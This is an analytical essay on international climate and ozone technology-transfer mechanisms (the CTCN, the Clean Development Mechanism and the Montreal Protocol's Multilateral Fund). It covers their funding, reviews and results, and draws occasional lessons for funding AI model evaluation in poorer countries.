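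The delays arise because UNEP's procedures for choosing consultants are complex, the Centre is often short of staff, and it has gone through long periods under interim leaders. Ernst & Young heard of projects that were no longer relevant by the time they began. AI models go out of date faster than flood barriers, and a health ministry that waited two years for help with testing a model would probably find that the developer had already withdrawn it.

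Once contracted, the winning bidder carries out the studies, training or pilot. The Centre will spend at most $300,000 on a request, a limit that its Board raised for the first time in 2025. This is enough for a study, some training and perhaps a demonstration, but not for running a service for years. Several projects that ended in LDCs in 2025, such as real-time flood mapping in Mali and the digital collection of climate observations in Malawi, will need funding for data connections and staff in later years.

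How the bidder works matters as much as the budget. Some people who gave the CTCN's assistance lower marks complained that consultants worked remotely instead of in the field and involved local partners too little. Consultants who work only from an office in Europe can deliver a report, but they can pass on very little tacit knowledge.

Burundi's pilot had better prospects of further funding than most, because its funder backed it from the start and also had larger grants to give. Across the programme, $17 million became available for expanding projects. CTCN planned to submit a $5 million concept note to the Adaptation Fund in October 2026 to expand the use of the barrier. Even so, the barrier will count as technology transfer only if Burundians can set it up, repair it and replace it without the foreign team.

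In Uganda, also an LDC, a project that ended in 2025 helped the country write a funding proposal for another project, based on the results of its needs assessment. The GEF has paid for projects in Uganda and Tanzania that grew out of needs assessments, but a country can also spend years in this process and receive only documents.

The last step is to return a few years after a project ends and check whether the technology is still in use. The second independent review recommended in 2021 that the CTCN do this regularly. The Centre presented a follow-up form to its Board in April 2024, tested it in 2025 and planned to use it more widely in 2026. Most of its projects since 2013 therefore had no systematic check of this kind.

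### What the reviewers found

Ernst & Young's review covers 2021 to 2025. The firm read the CTCN's documents and outside publications, interviewed 22 people, and surveyed focal points, Network members and the local organisations that had received help. Few of those surveyed answered. The firm did not plan country visits, so it relied on what people told it and on the CTCN's own figures.

An earlier evaluation is better evidence of what happened locally. *Terminal Evaluation of the UNEP Projects* (Bech, 2025) summarises this study, which covered 2013 to 2022. The evaluators visited six countries, including the LDCs Laos, Malawi and Zambia. They held 124 interviews there and another 44 with people who worked at the global level, and looked closely at 22 projects. UNEP's own evaluation office produced the study, so the host was in a sense evaluating itself, but it rated overall performance only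 "Moderately Satisfactory".

The individual ratings are more informative. They were lower for the results the projects were meant to achieve than for the work the CTCN controlled. The evaluators found the delivery of outputs, such as studies and training, satisfactory. They found progress towards outcomes only moderately satisfactory and uneven, and a lasting impact "moderately likely". There were good examples, but Bech describes them as "case by case, rather than a result of a systematic practice".

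Ernst & Young's findings follow the same pattern. Survey respondents gave the assistance an average of 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 4 for relevance to their country's needs, and focal points and beneficiaries both gave it 3.2 for satisfaction. These scores are good, but they come from people who received the assistance for free and may want more, and so few replied that the averages could be noticeably too high or too low. Still, the interviews also support the finding on relevance, which makes sense because the body works on requests from countries.

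The CTCN also beat most of its targets, often by a wide margin.

| What the CTCN counts | Yearly target | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Policies, plans, laws and similar documents that its projects supported | 10 | 68 |
| People who attended training | 1,000–1,500 | 3,067 |
| Countries with a stronger national system of innovation | 4–5 | 15 |
| Events on climate research and innovation | 5 | 23 |
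| Events held with climate funds and financial institutions | 3–5 | 11 |
| Partnerships | 5–10 | 5 |

These results are less impressive than they first appear. A result almost seven times its target probably means that the target was too low. The number of policies and plans rose from 21 in 2024 to 68 in 2025, although the CTCN finished about as many projects in 2025 as in an average year. A few projects may have produced many documents, or the counting may have changed. More importantly, most of the table measures activity. The CTCN does report 59 technologies for 2025, but it only "anticipated" that they would be transferred or deployed as a result of its work. One programme that ended that year, on climate change and conflict, reached 8,166 people directly and 515,700 indirectly, or about 63 indirect beneficiaries for each direct one.

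A training programme for AI evaluators could easily fill the same kind of table with workshops and certificates. It would be more useful to count the institutes that tested a new model without help within a year of the training.

The review's criticisms mostly concern what happens after the CTCN gives advice. The CTCN is supposed to connect countries with technology suppliers, and it recorded 23 "matchmaking opportunities" at an industry fair in South Korea in 2024. According to people Ernst & Young interviewed, matchmaking usually goes no further than introductions. Only 29% of the Network members who answered the survey had formed a partnership with a focal point, though most had joined to find contracts and contacts.

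Few projects go on to large-scale finance. UNFCCC cites the GEF projects in Uganda and Tanzania and a Kenyan bank that the Green Climate Fund helped to prepare a project, but concludes that cooperation with the two funds has not produced many such cases. One obstacle is that the funds keep changing their priorities, so a study that fitted their criteria at the start may not fit them by the end. Another is that the official in a recipient government who deals with the CTCN is often not the one who deals with the Green Climate Fund, and the two may hardly talk to each other.

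The CTCN itself has also lost capacity. When UNIDO left, some of its technical specialists went too, and the CTCN's presence in Latin America and Asia weakened. Responsibilities became clearer under UNEP alone, but interviewees thought that raising money and approving projects took longer than before. Short contracts and high turnover have made it hard for the CTCN to keep the know-how it is meant to transfer.

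### Fifty million dollars in five years

The CTCN, which serves roughly 150 developing countries, received about $50.2 million in cash over five years: $12.1 million in 2021, $14.2 million in 2022, $9.4 million in 2023, $4.7 million in 2024 and $9.8 million in 2025. The British AI safety institute received more than that five-year total in 2025 alone.

In those five years the CTCN completed 147 projects, about one for each country it serves. Dividing the receipts by the projects gives about $340,000 each, but this is only a rough guide to what a project costs, for several reasons:

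- Receipts are not spending. A donor may pay in 2022 for work that continues until 2026, and money from before 2021 paid for part of the projects that ended early in the period.
- The 133 projects that were unfinished at the end of 2025 had already used some of the money.
- The money also pays for the secretariat, training courses, regional meetings and publications.
- Some help never appears as cash. South Korea supported two of the projects completed in 2025 free of charge.

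The quotient almost certainly overstates what reaches a typical project, since it exceeds even the new ceiling of $300,000 per request. Two of the CTCN's current programmes give a better estimate. A European Commission grant of $2.1 million covers seven projects, or $300,000 each, and the second phase of the Adaptation Fund programme has $10 million for 60 projects, or about $167,000 each.

The swings in income may do more harm than the low total. Receipts in 2024 were a third of those in 2022, and then they doubled. With such an unsteady income, an organisation can't easily hire procurement specialists on permanent contracts, and the lack of them is one reason for the delays. The Advisory Board approved a 2026 budget 9% larger than the one for 2025, but this is only planned spending. Ernst & Young expects voluntary contributions to fall over the next few years. By early 2026, three years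 into its current five-year programme, the CTCN had raised 66% of what it raised for the whole previous programme, which the firm regards as no improvement.

The source of the money also affects what countries ask for. The European Commission, the largest donor, paid for 12 of the 29 projects completed in 2025, and the Adaptation Fund paid for eight. More than half of the 29 dealt with adaptation alone, which CTCN attributes largely to the priorities of those two programmes. Many of the projects were in Africa because both programmes favour LDCs. A focal point who knows which programmes have money will tend to ask for what they fund, although many of the countries that made these requests may well have wanted help with adaptation anyway. If the main donor for AI evaluation cared mostly about bioweapons, a health ministry worried about bad medical advice might learn to ask for tests for bioweapons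 risk.

### Why the promise fell short

Developing countries' explanation is that the rich countries did not pay. Article 4.5 mentions finance, yet the CTCN depends on voluntary contributions from a few donors, and it told the convention's members in every annual report from 2021 to 2025 that it had too little money. Governments and the Advisory Board have kept giving it new tasks without new funds. Some Board members from developing countries also want more say. Several people saw the current programme's themes as "top-down" because the themes limit what a country can request. In the wider negotiations, developing countries have also long argued that patents make clean technology too expensive and that advice is no substitute for the technology itself.

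Developed countries usually point out, as in the debates on TRIPS, that companies own most of the technology. They argue that recipients can best attract it with good policies, reliable institutions and a market. About a fifth of the CTCN's projects in 2025 fit this view, since they concerned laws, plans and regulations. Donors want clearer evidence of the CTCN's results. A few funding agencies told Ernst & Young that the programme was still too broad and its direction unclear, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint that it is too narrow.

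The donors' concern about management is reasonable, since more money would not by itself simplify UNEP's procurement rules, which have also made it harder for the CTCN to accept money from companies and foundations. But their demand for evidence is partly circular. Checking on a project three years after it ended costs money, and the CTCN has had little to spare. Without such checks it can't show donors that its projects last, which makes them reluctant to give more. Ernst & Young's first recommendation is to make the checks a permanent service with enough resources, partly to raise funds. Someone would have to pay for the service's first few years, before it produced any evidence.

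The small budget seems to be the deeper problem, because it causes several of the others. Understaffing causes some of the delays, and a project worth $300,000 at most can hardly include years of joint work. The CTCN could do fewer projects more thoroughly. Ernst & Young suggests this when it recommends fitting support to each country's capacity "even if that means intervening in fewer projects overall". That would be good advice for transfer, but it is awkward for a body that answers to nearly 200 governments, because some countries would wait ten years for their turn instead of five.

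Sharing projects between countries might help, and the firm recommends it where neighbours have similar needs. So far there is little demand for it. Only two of the 147 completed projects involved more than one country, and 38% of survey respondents did not think such projects worked better. Governments may prefer a project of their own. A shared project could be easier to justify for AI evaluation, since countries that use the same model in the same language need many of the same tests.

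### Belém and Antalya

At the COP30 climate conference in Belém in November 2025, governments extended the Centre's term until the end of 2041, revised its functions and began a competition to choose its host, according to the UNFCCC. The term is unusually long for an aid body, but the Centre does not have the funding to match it.

They also launched the Belém Technology Implementation Programme, which is meant to move countries from plans to working technology. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) lists it among the decisions that went through fairly smoothly. The reason may be that it requires little of anyone with money. UNFCCC's *A new era for climate technology to support developing countries* explains that the programme will run until at least 2034. The CTCN and the Technology Executive Committee, which lack money, have to build it into their work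 plans, hold global and regional dialogues and report every year. The Green Climate Fund, the GEF, the Adaptation Fund, development banks, companies and foundations are only "invited" to support it.

The next conference, COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, made news mostly for what it failed to agree. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the main political text, and many developing countries complained about the lack of progress on finance. None of the article's 18 headings on the formal negotiations is about technology.

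Governments did adopt seven decisions on technology, according to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), a report for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that generally sides with developing countries. The most significant decision settled who would host the Centre. UNEP had applied to continue, and UNIDO had made a rival bid with the United Nations Office for Project Services (UNFCCC, *Host of the Climate Technology Centre*). A draft from the preparatory talks in June named UNEP as host.

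That draft also shows how far governments were prepared to go on funding. It called for a plan to raise funds within six months of the new hosting agreement taking effect. Negotiators had yet to choose between two options for the focal points, whose lack of resources two consecutive reviews had criticised. One option, in UNFCCC's text, would invite UNEP to "explore opportunities for increasing funding" for their technical and logistical support. This would give the task to UNEP, the host, which depends on donors, without obliging any donor to contribute. Chatterjee and Kung describe the decisions the conference adopted as weak and blame resistance from developed countries.

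## The Clean Development Mechanism: transfer as a by-product of carbon credits

The CTCN depends on donations, whereas an older part of the climate regime, the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), relied on profit. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 created the CDM so that companies in developing countries could sell emission cuts to buyers in rich countries, and many governments hoped that cleaner technology would come with the money. Seres (2008), in *Analysis of Technology Transfer in CDM Projects*, put the planned investment in registered projects at a little under $5 billion, roughly 90 times the cash that the CTCN received from 2021 to 2025. Companies would have spent some of the CDM investment anyway, for instance on power stations.

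### How a project earned credits

The protocol limited the emissions of most rich countries, which could meet part of their limit by paying for cuts elsewhere. Take a landfill in Mexico whose rotting rubbish gives off methane, a strong greenhouse gas. The owner could capture the gas, burn it, and earn credits as follows:

1. The owner writes a project design document. It describes the technology, estimates the cut in emissions, and argues that the project would not go ahead without the credits.
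2. The host government approves the project and may add conditions of its own.
3. An independent auditor checks the document and invites public comments.
4. The CDM's Executive Board registers the project, on average about a year after it started.
5. The owner measures the cuts, an auditor verifies them, and the Board issues one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.
6. The owner sells the credits, for example to a European power company, which counts them against its own limit.

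None of these steps requires foreign technology. Developers are asked on the form how technology reaches the host country, but the rules do not define transfer, and a developer could answer "none" and still earn credits. Developers of almost half the projects did so in 2010. Few host governments explicitly required transfer, though they could have. China asked developers to promote it in general but did not require it for each project. South Korea had a firmer rule, and developers there had claimed transfer for about half of their projects by 2008, compared with 36% worldwide.

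### What the project documents show

Every project had to publish its design document, so researchers had far better data than anyone has on the incentives reported under TRIPS. Haites, Duan and Seres read the documents of 854 projects for *Technology transfer by CDM projects* (2006) and recorded whether each one claimed transfer. Seres then did the same for 3,296 projects on behalf of the climate convention's secretariat. The secretariat extended the work to 4,984 projects in *The Contribution of the Clean Development Mechanism under the Kyoto Protocol* (UNFCCC, 2010). *Technology transfer in the CDM* (Murphy, Kirkman and colleagues, 2015) later covered the 3,949 projects registered by March 2012. Seres and Haites worked on all four studies, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

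| Study | Projects | Share claiming transfer | Their share of expected emission cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haites and colleagues | 854 | About a third | Almost two thirds |
| Seres | 3,296 | 36% | 59% |
| UNFCCC | 4,984 | 30% | 48% |
| Murphy and colleagues | 3,949 | At least 39% | Not given |

The 30% figure is probably too low because it counts projects as having no technology transfer if their documents don't mention it. This was the case for about a quarter of the projects in the 2010 study. Without them, the share involving transfer rises to 40% of projects and 59% of expected emission cuts.

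Larger projects claimed transfer more often. UNFCCC's figures imply that about 25% of projects small enough to use the simplified rules claimed it, compared with 35% of the rest. Dechezleprêtre, Glachant and Ménière (2008), in *The Clean Development Mechanism and the international diffusion of technologies*, found the same effect of size in a statistical analysis of 644 registered projects. They also found that transfer was 50% more likely where a subsidiary of a rich-country company ran the project. Transfer was also more likely where a buyer had already signed up for the credits, but by a smaller margin.

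The type of project mattered even more. Among projects whose documents addressed transfer, all those destroying nitrous oxide at chemical plants claimed it, as did 91% of those destroying HFCs, a family of very strong greenhouse gases. The share was 82% for landfill gas, 34% for wind and 13% for hydropower, which most host countries could already build.

The 22 HFC and 70 nitrous oxide gas-destruction projects made up less than 2% of all projects but accounted for 19% of the expected emission cuts. A solar project needed about 120 times as much investment per tonne cut as a nitrous oxide project. Developers went for cheap cuts, so they transferred the technology that earned credits, whether or not the host country had much other use for it. Equipment that destroys one waste gas at one chemical plant helps the climate, but people elsewhere in the economy learn very little from it.

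Of the projects that claimed transfer in 2010, 52% expected both equipment and knowledge, 34% expected only equipment, and 14% expected only knowledge. The UNFCCC counted training and the hiring of foreign experts as knowledge.

About 84% of the projects with a known foreign source got their technology from rich countries, led by Germany, the United States and Japan. For most project types with enough data, developers could choose among suppliers from nine or more countries, and the UNFCCC concluded that no supplier could hold back the technology or keep its price high. This is some evidence that patents were not the main obstacle, though the data would not include projects that patent holders had blocked.

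### Checking the developers' word

All these percentages come from what developers wrote about their own projects, usually before building them. When the UNFCCC did its count, the Board had registered fewer than half of the 4,984 projects. Developers also had a reason to exaggerate the transfer, because unfamiliar foreign technology makes it easier to argue that a project needs the credits and may please the host government.

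UNFCCC tested the claims by writing to the developers of the 3,296 projects in Seres's study, and 370 replied.

- Of 159 projects whose documents claimed transfer, 89% confirmed it.
- Of 116 whose documents ruled it out, 88% confirmed that there was none.
- Of 85 whose documents did not mention it, 58% reported transfer.

If the last figure holds for all the documents that don't mention transfer, about 44% of the projects in the 2010 study involved it. The documents were much less accurate about the form of transfer than about whether it occurred. The survey raised the estimated share of transfers that combined equipment and knowledge from 51% to 69%, and lowered the share that involved knowledge alone from 18% to 6%.

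This is mildly reassuring about honesty, but the survey asked the same developers to confirm their own statements, and only 11% answered. *Factors driving international technology transfer* (Gandenberger, Bodenheimer and colleagues, 2015) reports a separate 2013 survey that asked participants how much had been transferred rather than whether anything had. About two thirds of respondents were on the receiving side. Respondents reported more equipment transfer than the documents did for 27% of projects and less for 9%. For knowledge transfer, they reported more for 32% and less for 12%. So the documents don't seem to overstate transfer, at least as participants saw it. But there were only 137 replies, and Gandenberger and colleagues acknowledge that people whose projects involved little transfer may not have bothered to answer.

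The developers' definition of "transfer" is a bigger problem than their honesty. Nearly all of them took it to mean using equipment or knowledge not previously available in the country. A factory that imports a German machine and sends two operators on a short course meets that standard whether or not its staff can later run the machine unaided, and no document could establish that in advance. *Technology transfer under the Clean Development Mechanism* (Das, 2011) applied an explicit definition to the first 1,000 registered projects and concluded that the CDM's contribution "can at best be regarded as minimal". Das and the UNFCCC probably reached different conclusions more because they counted different things than because they had different facts.

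The surveys also leave unclear how tacit knowledge moves. Gandenberger and colleagues expected joint ventures and subsidiaries to transfer more than exports, because their staff work side by side, but found that exports were associated with more transfer. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result on subsidiaries. It may be because companies that sell complicated machines also send people to install them and train the buyer's staff.

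### Who got the projects

By 2010, China hosted 40% of the projects, India 25% and Brazil 7%. All of Africa, including better-off countries such as South Africa, had 2.6%, according to Gandenberger and colleagues. Seres's slightly older figures show where the LDCs stood. The last column is the number of projects multiplied by the share that claimed transfer.

| Host | Projects in 2008 | Share of all projects | Share claiming transfer | Approximate number claiming transfer |
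|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,168 | 35% | 28% | 327 |
| India | 902 | 27% | 16% | 144 |
| Brazil | 274 | 8% | 28% | 77 |
| Mexico | 180 | 5% | 91% | 164 |
| All LDCs | 23 | 0.7% | 65% | 15 |

The percentages alone are quite misleading. An LDC project was more than twice as likely as a Chinese one to claim foreign technology, but China had over 20 times as many projects that claimed it. Haites and colleagues found no close link between transfer and a country's size or income, but they were describing only the projects that existed, and most of the inequality lay in which countries got projects at all.

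Market size explains much of the difference between countries. The CDM paid for each tonne of emissions cut, so a country needed large emissions before it could sell large cuts. China had chemical plants, coal mines and growing demand for electricity, while Burundi had very few cuts to sell, however badly it needed technology.

Transaction costs made this worse, because a small project needed its own design document, auditor and measurements just as a large one did. At €10 a credit, the average HFC project, with 3.7 million tonnes a year, would earn €37 million annually, while the average small-scale project, with 29,000 tonnes, would earn €290,000. Simplified rules for small projects reduced the paperwork but could not make up for that difference. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues thought that transfer also has fixed costs, which would explain why small projects less often involved it. The few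 LDC projects were larger than average, at 229,000 tonnes a year against 144,000. With only 23 of them, one or two very large projects could account for this, but it is also what one would expect if transaction costs had kept out smaller projects in those countries.

The evidence on absorptive capacity is contradictory. UNFCCC found transfer more likely in countries with less technical capacity, Murphy and colleagues found it more likely where the country already had capacity in the particular technology, and Gandenberger and colleagues found no relation. Some of these findings can be reconciled if, as Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggested, a country needs a certain level of skill to take in a technology but increasingly has its own suppliers beyond that level. All these analyses start from projects already proposed, so they leave out countries with too few engineers or consultants to prepare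 one and probably understate how much capacity matters.

A commercial incentive for AI evaluation would likely favour the same countries. A developer might well pay for testing in Hindi to win customers in India, but would have much less reason to pay for testing in Kirundi.

### Why Chinese projects stopped importing

Of the Chinese projects that entered the system in 2004 and 2005 and stated whether they involved technology transfer, over 90% claimed that they did. For projects that entered in 2009 and 2010, the share was 14%. The rate also fell in Brazil and India, from lower starting points, but stayed high in other countries. The UNFCCC treats the decline as a success, reasoning that early projects built up skills and suppliers that later ones could use.

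UNFCCC's statistical model provides some support for this. After allowing for a project's size, type, country and year, each earlier project of the same type in a country slightly lowers the odds of transfer, and a hundred earlier projects lower them by about 45%. If the CDM did help to create local suppliers, that would be its best result, because companies would have learned to do the work without foreign help.

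But the decline is partly built into the measure. If transfer means equipment that was not previously available in the country, a wind farm that uses the same turbines as an earlier one cannot count. The mix of projects also moved from gas destruction towards hydropower and wind, where transfer was rarer. And China was acquiring technology in other ways at the same time. UNFCCC itself cites research that attributes only part of the spread of wind technology to the CDM. (It also exaggerates how far China had fallen below average, by comparing a Chinese rate of 19% that includes the silent documents with a global rate of 40% that excludes them. The comparable global rate is 30%.)

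So it is hard to say how much carbon credits helped China, which had the engineers, the factories and a home market large enough to make copying or redesigning a turbine worthwhile. A least developed country with two projects of different types had no such opportunity, even if both used the best foreign equipment.

### When the credits lost their value

By 2012 the CDM had more than 4,500 registered projects, according to CDC Climat's *10 lessons from 10 years of the CDM*. But most of the demand for credits was in Europe, where the price fell from more than €10 for most of the time between 2008 and mid-2011 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. Recession had reduced European companies' emissions, and so their need for credits, while the supply kept growing. At 50 cents a credit, the average small-scale project would earn €14,500 a year, which might not even pay for the auditor. Developers largely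 stopped proposing new projects.

Some existing projects were more exposed to the fall in credit prices than others. A wind farm could still sell its electricity, but a landfill that only burned its gas had nothing else to sell. Seres had pointed out that where credits were the only income, it was fair to attribute the whole investment to the CDM. Those projects therefore had the best claim to additionality, but their operators had the least reason to keep them running once the price fell. They were also among the most likely to have brought in foreign technology. The studies of transfer do not show how much of that equipment fell idle. UNFCCC's data end in 2010 and Murphy and colleagues' in March 2012. Gandenberger and colleagues did their survey after the collapse, but participants' estimates of how much equipment arrived do not show whether it was still in use.

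The collapse also undermined the one strong preference that LDCs received. From 2013, the European Union accepted credits from newly registered projects only if the projects were in LDCs. At ten euros a credit, some developers might have started projects in Malawi or Laos, but by then hardly anyone wanted the credits.

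## The Montreal Protocol: a fund that paid the added costs

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, limits chemicals such as CFCs, which companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries contribute to a fund that covers the extra costs developing countries incur in obeying the treaty. By contrast, a chemical plant that sold carbon credits could earn many times what it had spent on cutting its emissions. The Protocol's members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. TRIPS, the CTCN and the CDM have achieved nothing comparable, though the Protocol also had advantages that funding could not provide.

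### Why developing countries joined

The 1987 text let developing countries delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person each year. In practice the gap for CFCs was longer, since rich countries had to stop using them by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. Before then, developing countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1999, then cut it 50% by 2005 and 85% by 2007.

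The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and later stop selling to them, and they restricted trade in products that contained CFCs. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, describes the Protocol as one of the first environmental agreements to use trade sanctions. A country that stayed out risked losing customers for any refrigerators it exported and, if it had no CFC factory, the supplies it needed to repair its own.

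China and India stayed out of the treaty at first. They had done little of the damage to the ozone layer, could make CFCs themselves, and expected many more of their households to buy refrigerators. The original treaty offered no money for switching to substitutes. In London in June 1990, the members added the Multilateral Fund, and both countries joined within about two years. They had leverage because their populations were so large that their CFC use could have undone much of what the rich countries' cuts achieved.

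The members also made developing countries' duties conditional on receiving help. Under Article 5(5) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as amended, these countries' ability to comply depends on whether the promised finance and technology arrive. A government that has taken all practicable steps and still cannot comply for lack of help may notify the Secretariat. The members must then meet to decide what to do, and they cannot start non-compliance proceedings against that country before the meeting. Article 4.7 of the climate convention contains a similar condition but no such procedure.

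The terms that China and India held out for apply to every developing country in the treaty, so small states such as Burundi got them without any leverage of their own.

### Who pays and who decides

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 10*, the fund "shall meet all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, and contributions to it must be additional to other aid. Rich countries contribute according to the scale the United Nations uses to divide its own budget, whereas the CTCN depends on donations.

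A government can still pay an assessed contribution late. In 1991 the head of UNEP complained that a shortage of money was holding up several developing countries' proposals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Aid for Third World Slow to Arrive*. An American official replied that two UN agencies had drawn up overlapping plans, so vague that paying for them would be "foolish". The CTCN's donors make much the same complaint today. The ozone fund's income nevertheless became remarkably steady. TEAP's *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) lists what governments agreed to pay in each three-year period from 1994 to 2026, and the amount never fell below $400 million or rose above $526 million. (TEAP is the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a group of experts who advise the treaty's members.)

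Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on the Executive Committee, which approves the fund's spending. Without consensus, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither donors nor recipients can impose a decision on the other. In 2025 the members included Lesotho and Togo, both least developed countries, along with Japan and the United States. Votes are extremely rare anywhere in the ozone regime. In July 2026 delegates heard that a disputed seat on another committee might force the first vote in the treaty's 40 years, according to an Ozone Secretariat meeting report.

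Equal voting also gives donors considerable protection, because the fund meets all *agreed* incremental costs and the committee cannot agree on any without the donors' consent.

### What a factory could claim

An incremental cost is the difference between what a company spends under the treaty and what it would have spent without it. Suppose a refrigerator factory uses 50 tonnes of CFCs a year, both as the cooling fluid and to blow the insulating foam. Investors from a rich country own 20% of the factory. The amounts below are invented, but the items follow the fund's rules.

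| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Foam equipment, with ventilation and gas alarms because the new foaming agent is flammable | $500,000 |
| Equipment for filling and leak-testing with the new cooling fluid | $200,000 |
| Training, trials and help from the supplier | $60,000 |
| Extra cost of the new cooling fluid for one year | $90,000 |
| Saving on the cheaper foaming agent for one year | −$50,000 |
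| Value of the extra capacity of the new machines | −$100,000 |
| **Incremental cost** | **$700,000** |
| Foreign owners' 20% | −$140,000 |
| **Grant** | **$560,000** |

The grant comes to $11.20 for each kilogram of CFCs that the factory stops using. The committee capped this figure for each industry, and the cap for household refrigerators was about $14, so the project would qualify. The committee also refused to pay for production lines built after July 1995. Otherwise a company could have opened a CFC line just to have the fund replace it.

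Engineers and accountants argued over every row of this table, but they were arguing about machines with known prices in a factory with a known output. This gave them a much stronger basis for judging additionality than the TRIPS reports did, although a factory that would soon have switched anyway could still collect a grant.

Since then the committee has moved most of its support from single factories to national plans. It pays in instalments, and independent verifiers check what the country has cut. MOPAN's *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020), an assessment by a network of 19 countries that finance such bodies, lists this verification among the fund's main strengths.

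The method would be hard to apply to the AI fund now under discussion. A health ministry that has never tested a model has no earlier spending to compare with, so its incremental cost is the whole cost. It also has no treaty obligation to test, so there is no cost of compliance to calculate. Donors would have to agree on a budget in some other way.

### A paid office in every country

The fund's grants for government offices are a better precedent. Its committee approved the first ones in June 1992, under the name "institutional strengthening". They pay for a national ozone unit, usually a few officials in the environment ministry. The unit drafts regulations, runs import licensing with customs, prepares projects for the fund and collects data.

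About 146 countries have received these grants, and all but Croatia and Romania still do. The minimum grant is $60,000 a year. The decision to have governments renew the grants every three years instead of every two also raised the amounts by 38%. TEAP expects the grants to cost $44.9 million from 2027 to 2029, or roughly $104,000 per country per year, including fees for some of the UN agencies that manage them. The ozone offices alone would get about $15 million a year, more than the CTCN's average annual funding for all its work.

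Over three decades the grants have come to about $210 million, or 5% of everything the fund has approved. That averages about $1.4 million per country, which is less than many donors spend on a single project, but unlike project funding, the grants have continued. The CTCN's focal points have much the same role in their governments, but most get no budget for it.

The office also has work it cannot put off, because each country must report every year how much of each controlled chemical it has made, imported and exported. A country that fails to report is in breach of the treaty even if it has made all its required cuts. An ozone officer can cite this duty when asking customs for figures. An official in charge of AI testing would have no such argument unless a law or agreement required regular results.

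Ozone officers also belong to regional networks, which UNEP runs from five regional offices. At network meetings, they compare how they have dealt with problems such as illegal trade and the safety of flammable refrigerants. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and an officer from a neighbouring country with the same kind of border is a better source of it than a manual. TEAP estimates that the UNEP programme that runs the networks and helps countries comply in other ways will need $39.4 million from 2027 to 2029, almost as much as the grants themselves.

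TEAP describes the networks as very cost-effective. Its judgement deserves some caution because Suely Carvalho, who co-chaired the task force behind the report, used to head the ozone unit at the UN Development Programme, one of the agencies the fund pays. MOPAN is further removed from the fund and was also favourable, finding that partnerships with the national units had been key to carrying out the treaty. But its assessors relied on documents, interviews with staff of the fund and its agencies, and a survey of partners in 26 countries. They also found that the fund monitored institutional strengthening less well than factory projects, and that its evaluations tended to report results without explaining them. The evidence that the offices work therefore consists mostly of the fact that countries with offices met their targets. According to the Multilateral Fund, the committee adopted a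 policy in 2025 that gives the fund's evaluator more independence.

The offices are a qualified success by the strict definition of technology transfer. Their staff can do the work without foreign experts, but nearly all the offices still get money from abroad after more than 30 years. If it takes decades of foreign funding to keep a few officials working on refrigerants, a three-year grant is unlikely to leave a poor country with a lasting team of AI evaluators.

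Small countries have a further problem because some costs, such as those of new regulations, licensing systems and training curricula, hardly depend on a country's size. TEAP looked at one country in each of several size classes and separated these fixed costs from the other costs of that country's first plan to cut HFCs, which replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals.

| HFC use in servicing equipment, tonnes a year | Grant for the first plan | Fixed costs | Share of grant |
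|---|---|---|---|
| 15–40 | $145,000 | $58,500 | 40% |
| 80–120 | $170,000 | $94,935 | 56% |
| 160–200 | $190,000 | $116,400 | 61% |
| 300–360 | $360,000 | $120,100 | 33% |

The percentages are only a rough guide because the table has one country per class. But the largest users in the table consume about ten times as much as the smallest, while their fixed costs are only twice as high. Money a country spends on regulations can't go to training technicians. In 2023 TEAP pointed out that some small countries would get about as much for writing their plan as for the first stage of carrying it out. AI evaluation probably has even higher fixed costs, since a test of medical advice in Kirundi needs the same cases and graders whether a thousand people use the model or a million.

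### Results, and a smaller budget

By June 2026 the fund had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By 2025 it had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion. Developing countries have phased out CFCs, halons and three other kinds of chemical, and expect to eliminate HCFCs, the transitional substitutes for CFCs, by 2030. The projects cover about 510,000 tonnes of chemical production and consumption, weighted by how much each chemical damages ozone.

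Developing countries are ahead of schedule in phasing out HCFCs, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group (EIA, 2025). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all countries have also met their first targets for HFCs. The fund has approved $174.5 million for HFC plans in 91 countries.

These figures depend heavily on what governments report. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for years although countries reported almost no production. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. MOPAN regarded the fund's results as lasting "until the recent CFC-11 revelations" and wanted the fund to pay more attention to whether its results last. EIA has a similar worry about HCFCs, because developing countries' reported production has exceeded their reported consumption every year since 2014.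 The total excess equals more than a year and a half of consumption at the latest level.

Scientists could detect the CFC-11 emissions without relying on government reports because they can measure the gas in the air. But the global South has few monitoring stations. In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on new ones, partly because possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). AI has no comparable independent measurement, so a regulator that doubts a developer's report has to run its own tests.

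At the same meeting, in Kigali, governments agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million is new money, the smallest amount since the fund's first three years, even before adjusting for inflation. The other $335 million is left over from the previous period. TEAP had estimated that the fund needed between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat calls the agreed sum adequate, but EcoPortal reports that many delegates thought it did not meet their needs.

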